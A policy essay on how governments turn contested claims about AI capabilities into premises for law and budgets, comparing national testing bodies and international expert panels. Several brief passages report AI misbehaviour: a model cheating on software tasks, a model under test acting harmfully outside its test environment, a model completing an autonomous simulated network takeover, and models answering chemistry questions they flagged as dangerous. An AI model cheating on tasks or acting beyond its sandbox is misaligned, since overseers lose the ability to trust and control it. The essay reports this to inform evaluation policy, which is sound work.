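# How Governments Turn Disputed Claims About AI Capabilities into Premises for Policy

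## How a claim about AI becomes a premise for policy

Governments base laws, budgets and public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) partly on claims about what AI systems can do. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot or soon will be able to do some task, under stated or unstated conditions. Examples are "This chatbot can pass a law exam" and "AI cannot yet manage a project that lasts several days". A policy premise is a factual statement that a law, rule, budget or official warning depends on for its justification, so if the premise is false, the measure loses that justification even if it stays in force.

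The premises behind a policy are often unwritten. Some rules attach extra duties to any AI model whose training took more than a set number of computing operations, a cut-off known as a compute threshold. These rules rest on the premise that the computing power used in training is a fair guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers. That may weaken the premise even if the rule stays the same.

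### From a test score to a decision

Few policy premises come straight from an observation. Suppose a software company gives its model 100 questions from the kind of housing benefit exam that trainee caseworkers sit, and the model answers 88 correctly. This observed result is sound, within its limits, if the marking was right and the model had not seen the questions in training.

The company then states in a press release, "Our model can decide housing benefit claims." This general claim about ability holds only if exam questions resemble real cases, and they may not. An exam question supplies every fact and has one right answer, while a real file may lack a payslip or list two addresses. Which 12 questions the model got wrong also matters. If they all concerned disabled claimants, the company's claim fails for some of the people with most at stake.

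A consultant forecasts that by 2029 such models will decide most claims without human help. This assumes that scores will keep rising and that the gains will carry over from tidy questions to messy files. The minister's office turns the forecast into a claim about real-world effects, that the agency will need a third fewer caseworkers. This claim adds assumptions about people and institutions: the agency must buy the software and connect it to its records, the staff who check its work must catch its mistakes, and appeals must not rise sharply. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, separates technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes for much the same reason: a capable system brings no economic gain until organisations rebuild their work around it. Even the people using a tool can misjudge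 its effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, although it slowed experienced developers by 19% on complex tasks.

By the time the finance ministry drafts its budget, the claim has been reduced to one premise: "Processing costs will fall by 30% from 2029." The draft doesn't mention the 100 exam questions behind it. The decision to stop hiring caseworkers this year also requires a judgement about how many wrongly refused claims the saving is worth, which no test of the model can supply.

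Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that checking each step of such a chain separately is not enough. An official may have enough evidence to rely on each of two consecutive inferences but not enough to go from the first one's premise to the second one's conclusion. Suppose the benefits agency runs its own trial and finds that caseworkers with an AI product make fewer errors on its files. The exam and the trial were both sound, but the exam tested a bare model and the trial tested a product with a person checking it. The trial may well justify buying the product, but the exam score would not be part of that justification. Reynolds requires two findings to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period before they can be joined, unless someone supplies separate evidence to bridge the gap.

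The gap can be large. Reynolds recalls that sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of "hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level science questions. According to the UN panel, the best models answered 36% of them correctly in 2023 and around 95% by 2026, a level at which the test can hardly distinguish between strong models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes benchmark scores as in effect "a governance instrument", because press releases and regulatory filings rely on them to compare systems.

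Evaluation is the broader term for any structured test of what an AI system can or will do, including benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and trials in simulated computer networks. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a system's full ability, through the tools they give it, the wording of their instructions and the computing budget. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model stops being one when enough newer models surpass it.

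Policy documents repeatedly cite a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For software work, Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon of the best systems of late 2025 at just over two hours for a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes for 80%. Two officials could each quote one of these figures correctly and mistakenly believe that they disagreed about the technology.

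### Why competent people disagree about the same system

Much disagreement starts with the choice of task. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) wrote code that worked but still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The engineer who has to maintain such code will reject it, even though a tester who only runs it will pass it.

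The effort put into testing can matter as much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) each model could use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. This is because longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a high limit than older ones do. An analyst who had only the low-limit figures would therefore underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

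More computing power does not help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. The budget is also only one part of elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound because a more elaborate set-up around the model might have raised the scores further.

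Other errors push scores up. If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, it may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose this problem, called data contamination. Some testers now keep their questions private to prevent it.

AI systems also have uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged." They can fail at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, although people tend to assume that someone who can do hard things can do easy ones. Bengio and colleagues mention models that answer expert-level science questions yet miscount the objects in a picture, and a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Officials in Washington and Addis Ababa could therefore report honestly on the same product and reach opposite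 conclusions.

Finally, many of those who make claims about AI capabilities stand to gain from them. A company benefits from high estimates of its product's usefulness and low estimates of its danger, and it usually holds the best evidence on both. The UN panel observes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A company's claim may still be true, but outsiders often cannot tell whether the company made it carefully or because it was convenient.

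### Two kinds of error, and who pays

A government can overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. In the housing benefit case, an overestimate first harms claimants whom the system wrongly refuses, then the remaining caseworkers, who have too few colleagues to help with the appeals. By then the company has already been paid. Overestimating a danger also harms people, including firms that comply with a pointless rule and people who go without a useful product.

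People who make mistaken claims about AI seldom bear the consequences. Underestimating its usefulness hurts claimants who wait months for a decision that could have taken days, and underestimating its danger hurts whoever is exposed to it. Bengio and colleagues stress that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in fake sexual images, so the developer does not bear the full consequences of having been wrong.

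Academic research can unintentionally lead policymakers to underestimate AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is somewhat more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A headline such as "AI fails at diagnosis" can therefore rest on a cheap, outdated model with its reasoning features switched off. The size of the lag is less certain than its existence, because most papers gave no test date and the researchers assumed one six months before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that did state a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.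 The researchers also did not rerun the tests, so some of the reported failures might recur with the best model.

Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, while AISI finds that tests run on a small budget understate what it can do. The same score can therefore overstate what an ordinary office will get from the system and understate what a well-funded attacker will get. This means that adjusting every score in the same direction is not a safe rule for officials.

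### The evidence dilemma

Better tests would reduce these errors, but they take time to develop, and the systems change meanwhile. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The UN panel emphasizes timing more, warning that by the time governments have the evidence they need, they may have lost the chance to decide well. It nonetheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to tests that keep pace with the systems, methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release.

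The dilemma is sharpest late in the chain. Testers can measure a new model's score within days, but evidence about its effects on jobs, crime or public services builds up over years, by which time people are using a different model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which quotes an earlier international report on the dilemma, adds that policy can itself speed up the science. For example, a rule that requires companies to report incidents produces evidence that governments would not get by waiting.

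### What a usable premise must state

A premise has to state its conditions so that people can check it and later correct it. For the housing benefit case, it might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The company's model, version 4, with access to the agency's rulebook and a caseworker checking each decision |
| Task | Deciding new housing benefit claims |
| Conditions | 2,000 past claims from two offices, one attempt at each |
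| Date | Tested in March 2026 |
| Confidence | 80% confident that errors stay below 5% of claims |
| Source | The agency's own trial; the company supplied the software but did not mark the results |
| Date of review | September 2026, or on release of the next version if that comes sooner |

By comparison, "processing costs will fall by 30%" is barely a factual statement. Published research often lacks the same details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they checked gave the test date, and they propose a 13-item reporting checklist.

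The date of a claim about AI matters because capabilities can change within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an expert forecast of a 50% chance that AI would score at least 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. In July, the UN panel reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but a ministry that had planned around the forecast would have needed to review its plans within five months.

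Officials can write claims of this kind. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI gave the token budget, said performance was still rising at that limit, and warned that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. A minister can tell from this roughly what the tests did and didn't show.

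### Four views on what governments should do

One view is that governments should test the most capable systems themselves, with their own staff and access. Another is that they should rely on expert panels to set out what the research supports and where it is divided. A third, more cautious view is that they should have firm evidence of real effects before adopting any binding rule. The fourth is that they should act early by deciding now which measure will follow if a given capability appears.

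Several governments combine some of these approaches. Their proponents disagree about whether a test result can support the claims people base on it, whether anyone can be independent of the companies and still see enough, and whether a panel can work quickly without hiding its disagreements. They also disagree about which of the two errors does more harm, and whether a government that has acted on a wrong premise will correct it in time.

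## The case for governments testing AI systems themselves

A government that cannot test AI systems has to rely on others' claims about what they can do. It can believe the company that built a system, which has a stake in the answer, or the company's critics, who rarely have the model itself. Supporters of government testing think neither is a sound basis for a law or an official warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

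A minister who heard both sides of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 could not have told who was right. Anthropic thought the model's hacking ability dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and its launch had led to no catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because it may be due to safeguards, quick repairs or luck.

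Governments have knowledge for testing AI systems that nonprofits lack. Their weapons and intelligence specialists know which pieces of information a would-be attacker is missing, and much of that knowledge is secret. Government staff who ran a test will also know its limits when colleagues start to quote the result. Without these advantages, the need for state testing would be less obvious, because independent groups test models too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

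Governments also need test questions that are new to the models, because models can learn the answers to public ones. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds evaluations, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) when he argued that governments should have their own tests. Scale would like to sell them such tests, but the problem is real, and it affects any government that relies on public benchmarks.

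### The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. By 14 April, the technology news site The Decoder had reported the results of AISI's tests.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

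Each of those exercises tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

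With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps is probably the better guide to the size of the improvement, because it also draws on the failed attempts.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's staff had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. For these reasons, AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. AISI was just as careful about the model's failure to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

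That caution proved wise in May, when AISI tested a newer version of the model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had completed that simulation before.

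For a policymaker, AISI's work narrowed the dispute. Anthropic's model got further through the same network than any earlier model AISI had tried, so the jump in ability was real. The sceptics were also partly right. A chart that The Decoder reproduced in May shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also reached full network takeover in its best attempt, and nobody had yet shown that either model could defeat a competent security team. In line with its findings, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems properly and keep logs, which are the defences that a weakly protected network lacks.

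AISI could answer within a week because it had been building cyber tests since 2023. A government that starts writing its test on the day of the press release will be too late for the first decisions. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Within about five weeks of the announcement, a model had beaten both simulations, and AISI was building harder ones with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) treats this as a general weakness, with frontier models exposing the limits of current testing. A testing institute therefore needs ongoing funding to keep developing new tests.

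### How the testing bodies work

The UK, the US and the EU have built quite different arrangements, and the US now has two.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | Order of 2 June 2026 (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, 2023 | Executive order, 2023; now part of a standards agency | Executive order | AI Act, 2024 |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days | Compulsory on request, with fines for refusal |
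| Resources | £100 million for the taskforce it grew from | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Existing agency budgets | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties |
| Subject of tests | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities; safeguards | National security risks, including cyber and chemistry | Cyber abilities | Compliance with the Act; systemic risks |
| Publication | Selected results and methods | Selected results | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework | Confidential by default |
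| Recipients of results | Ministers, developers, often the public | Federal agencies, developers | NSA and other agencies; developers "as appropriate" | European Commission |

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government created it without an Act of Parliament, so it has no legal power to demand companies' models and has to ask for them. It does have money, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, enough to keep rebuilding its tests.

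The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that the center renegotiated existing terms to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

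Under the terms, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so without its safeguards. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

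CAISI also uses outside firms. With Scale it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. The government chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the capacity. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. A typical model answered about half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale's research lead was surprised that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway, which a test of chemical knowledge alone would not have shown.

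The public sees only part of this work. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new order. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Despite the reported pause, NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps a person do something harmful, with comments open until February 2027. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so CAISI can examine it without any company's permission.

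Only the EU has made access a legal duty. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or access to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models above a compute threshold have the heaviest duties.

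A legal power to demand access to a model is in theory the strongest of these arrangements, but its procedure suits an investigation better than a quick check. It also doesn't provide the staff and ready-made tests that let AISI answer within a week.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Mythos Preview also changed American policy. In June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to build a new system to review models with advanced hacking abilities. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

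The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

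Companies cannot train for a benchmark they cannot see, which is a clear advantage, but they also cannot check or dispute the result. As Breaking Defense (2026) reported, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that a developer cannot refuse the label even if it declines to hand over the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would on a federal standard.

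The government began restricting access to new models before the voluntary design was fully in place. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them until the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was using that phrase as a policy premise before the agencies had finished the benchmark that might have defined it, which was due in August. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

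A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies invited to a White House meeting had agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones planned for release. This avoids testing one system and releasing another, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

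Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. The government can test them without permission after release, but by then nobody can recall them. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models covered among the things the public did not know. Outsiders therefore cannot say how many models the government has reviewed under the framework, or whether a review has changed a release.

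### Objections and replies

Companies that volunteer their models for government testing can later withdraw them. SecureWorld wrote in May that every major US frontier lab was taking part in government testing, yet in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the company had not signed. Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that companies benefit from expert scrutiny and a credible reply to their critics. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want a repeatable process for future releases.

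The government can also pressure companies, as the June export controls showed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the arrangement is now voluntary "in name only" and that Congress should put it under clear rules and judicial review. The left-leaning think tank often opposes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the government using this power without proper procedures, which is a reason to prefer access by statute, as in the EU, but doesn't undermine the case for government testing.

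Cost is a harder problem to solve. Even the US has struggled to keep its testing centre, CAISI, staffed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials pushed out Collin Burns, CAISI's director in April 2026, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, had resigned by 20 July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) cites critics who warned that earlier federal job cuts had gutted the security teams needed for the work. Few other countries could match even this reduced capacity.

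Small countries may not have to do all their own testing. Any ministry could read AISI's findings on Mythos Preview for free, and AISI and CAISI have worked on tests together. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Germany is planning its own institute in modest stages and is already exchanging technical knowledge with France, the UK and the EU's AI Office. A small country could keep a handful of specialists who can interpret other people's tests and run a few in its own language or on its own public services.

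But a government that relies on another's tests also depends on the countries where the developers are based. The Brennan Center (2026), a US law and policy institute, described the June restrictions on Fable 5 as a "chaotic federal ban" on use by foreigners. It is also unclear whether any foreign government can qualify as a trusted partner under the August framework. An ally that relies on AISI's results may therefore depend indirectly on Washington's willingness to give AISI access to the model.

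The tester may also have its own aims. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, with a role in both "harnessing" and securing commercial AI. An official with that brief has some reason to avoid findings that would embarrass a leading American company. The NSA has a different conflict, because it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at doing so. Governments cannot simply give the work to someone neutral, because the people who best understand an attack are often in the agencies that carry out attacks. They can separate the staff who measure the technology from those who promote or exploit it, and have a second institute repeat important tests. Outsiders can also look for bias if the method and results are public, as with most of what AISI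 reported in April. Otherwise, readers have to trust the state much as they previously had to trust the company.

Testing can do harm. An unreleased model without safeguards is a target for theft, and the August framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident in which a model under test acted harmfully outside the test environment. Testers can reduce that danger by cutting the model off from the internet, but a real attacker would have internet access, so the safer test may understate what the model can do.

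## The case for shared expert panels

The UN panel's preliminary report finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier AI model. Their governments still have to decide whether to buy AI systems, regulate them or warn the public about them. A consensus assessment, in which a panel of experts states what the research supports and where it is divided, gives these governments a common reference that few of them could produce alone.

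Even governments that run tests need panels. AISI's work on Mythos Preview showed how far one model got through a simulated network, but it has no bearing on whether AI is destroying jobs or how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. The evidence on such questions comes from many, often conflicting studies in several disciplines. A ministry could ask its own staff to review them all, but the opposition or a rival country would have little reason to accept their conclusions.

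Supporters of panels care about who writes a text as well as what it contains, because a finding is hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda if the group behind it includes scientists from China, Russia and the United States. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the launch of its report that it recommends no policy by design, and that this makes it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to a United Nations transcript.

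Panels can also record disagreement openly. An official who wants to believe that AI progress is about to stop can usually find a professor who agrees. A good panel report makes it harder to rely on that professor alone, because it shows how much support the professor has and what evidence the other experts use. How well panels do this depends on their procedures, and the two main international panels work quite differently.

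### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned this report at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK to get a shared scientific account of the most capable AI systems. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. AISI and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

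A team of more than 30 people writes the text under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leaders. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to three groups of reviewers. The first is the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The second consists of senior advisers, who for the 2026 edition included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who have very different views on how much AI will change. The third comes from industry and civil society. In 2026 it included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 other organisations.

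None of these reviewers can insist on a change. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate", that they jointly had full discretion over the content, and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. Governments do not approve the text, whereas they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. As chair, Bengio is responsible for it as a fair summary of the research, but under its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent even his own views.

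This procedure stops any government or company from vetoing an inconvenient sentence. But it also commits no government to the findings, so a country can nominate an adviser and then ignore the result. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. And because the chair has so much influence, a reader who thinks Bengio too worried about AI has a reason to discount the report. The breadth of the review partly answers this concern. Publishing the rejected comments, with the reasons for rejecting them, would answer it more fully.

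The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first, from January 2025. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers expected other assessments, including the one the UN was setting up, to cover such broader concerns.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest and keep doing so once appointed. One co-chair must come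 from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Bengio is the developed-country co-chair, and Ressa, who is from the Philippines, is the developing-country co-chair.

Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General chose 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the non-military uses of AI, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments then discuss policy separately, at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

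The resolution does not specify how members should approve a text or what a member who disagrees can do. On the day of the appointment, the British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

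The preliminary report of July 2026 says its content represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point, but it does not define "broad". Ressa described a stricter standard at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on". The exemption from endorsing every point suggests that not all 40 members agreed on every sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular finding had 40 supporters or 30.

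The panel wrote its preliminary report quickly. It first met on 3 March, met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and published the report on 1 July with figures through May. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half, in which the members covered seven domains, from technical progress to human rights and child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

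| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Countries and international organisations nominate the advisers; the writers work under the chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| How dissent appears | Mainly as competing possibilities in the text | Mainly as conflicting findings and a list of evidence gaps |
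| How often they publish | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between | Yearly, plus thematic briefs; first full report in 2027 |

### How each panel words a dispute

Researchers disagree sharply about how fast AI will progress between now and 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that the trajectory is uncertain but that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. They say progress could plausibly slow or level off (for instance, because data or energy runs short), continue at its present rate, or "accelerate dramatically" (for instance, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research).

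This is an honest summary of a divided field, and officials can see what to watch for because it names a cause for each outcome. But the passage attaches no probabilities to the outcomes. A finance ministry can tell that its plans should survive all three, but not which one should get most of the money. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition tries to be more specific, with scenarios and forecasts based on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Numerical forecasts can soon look wrong, as the FrontierMath forecast did within five months, but that is a poor reason to prefer a sentence that allows for every outcome.

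The UN panel is bolder on the same subject. It states that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and it lists possible trajectories from larger models in the short term to self-improving agents and exponential acceleration in the long term. It gives no dates or probabilities for these stages. It mentions that shortages of energy and good data could slow progress, but it includes no trajectory in which progress stalls. Bengio was clearer about the uncertainty when he spoke to reporters. He said that some researchers expect a plateau, that he saw no evidence of one, and that nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months ahead. So a text that 40 people negotiated isn't always more cautious than one that a single chair is responsible for.

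The panel records the conflicting evidence on jobs more usefully. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel reports both findings and concludes, in its list of evidence gaps, that current research doesn't allow a clear answer about the labour market.

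It also explains the difference by saying that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers and the panel gives no age range for the Danish one, so part of the difference may come from which workers the researchers counted.

An official who finds the same claim in both reports should be careful about counting it twice. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel. Two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the panel. The panel's report repeatedly cites the safety report, including for its account of the evidence dilemma.

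### Technology assessment for legislatures

International panels write for every government at once, so they can't follow one country's bills. Some parliaments have built their own capacity for technology assessment, which means analysing the state of a technology and its consequences to inform legislators. Legislators particularly need this because the ministries that propose laws have far more experts than they do.

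The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. It produced about 750 studies. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Congressional committees requested studies and the board chose which to approve, so neither party could use the office on its own. For each study, the staff recruited a panel of outside experts and interested groups to comment on drafts. As with the International AI Safety Report, these advisers did not have to endorse the result, and the office took full responsibility for it. Its reports usually set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

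In 1984 OTA published a paper on a disputed claim about a technology that did not yet exist. President Reagan had proposed the year before to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The physicist Ashton Carter, who much later became defence secretary, wrote the paper and judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it.

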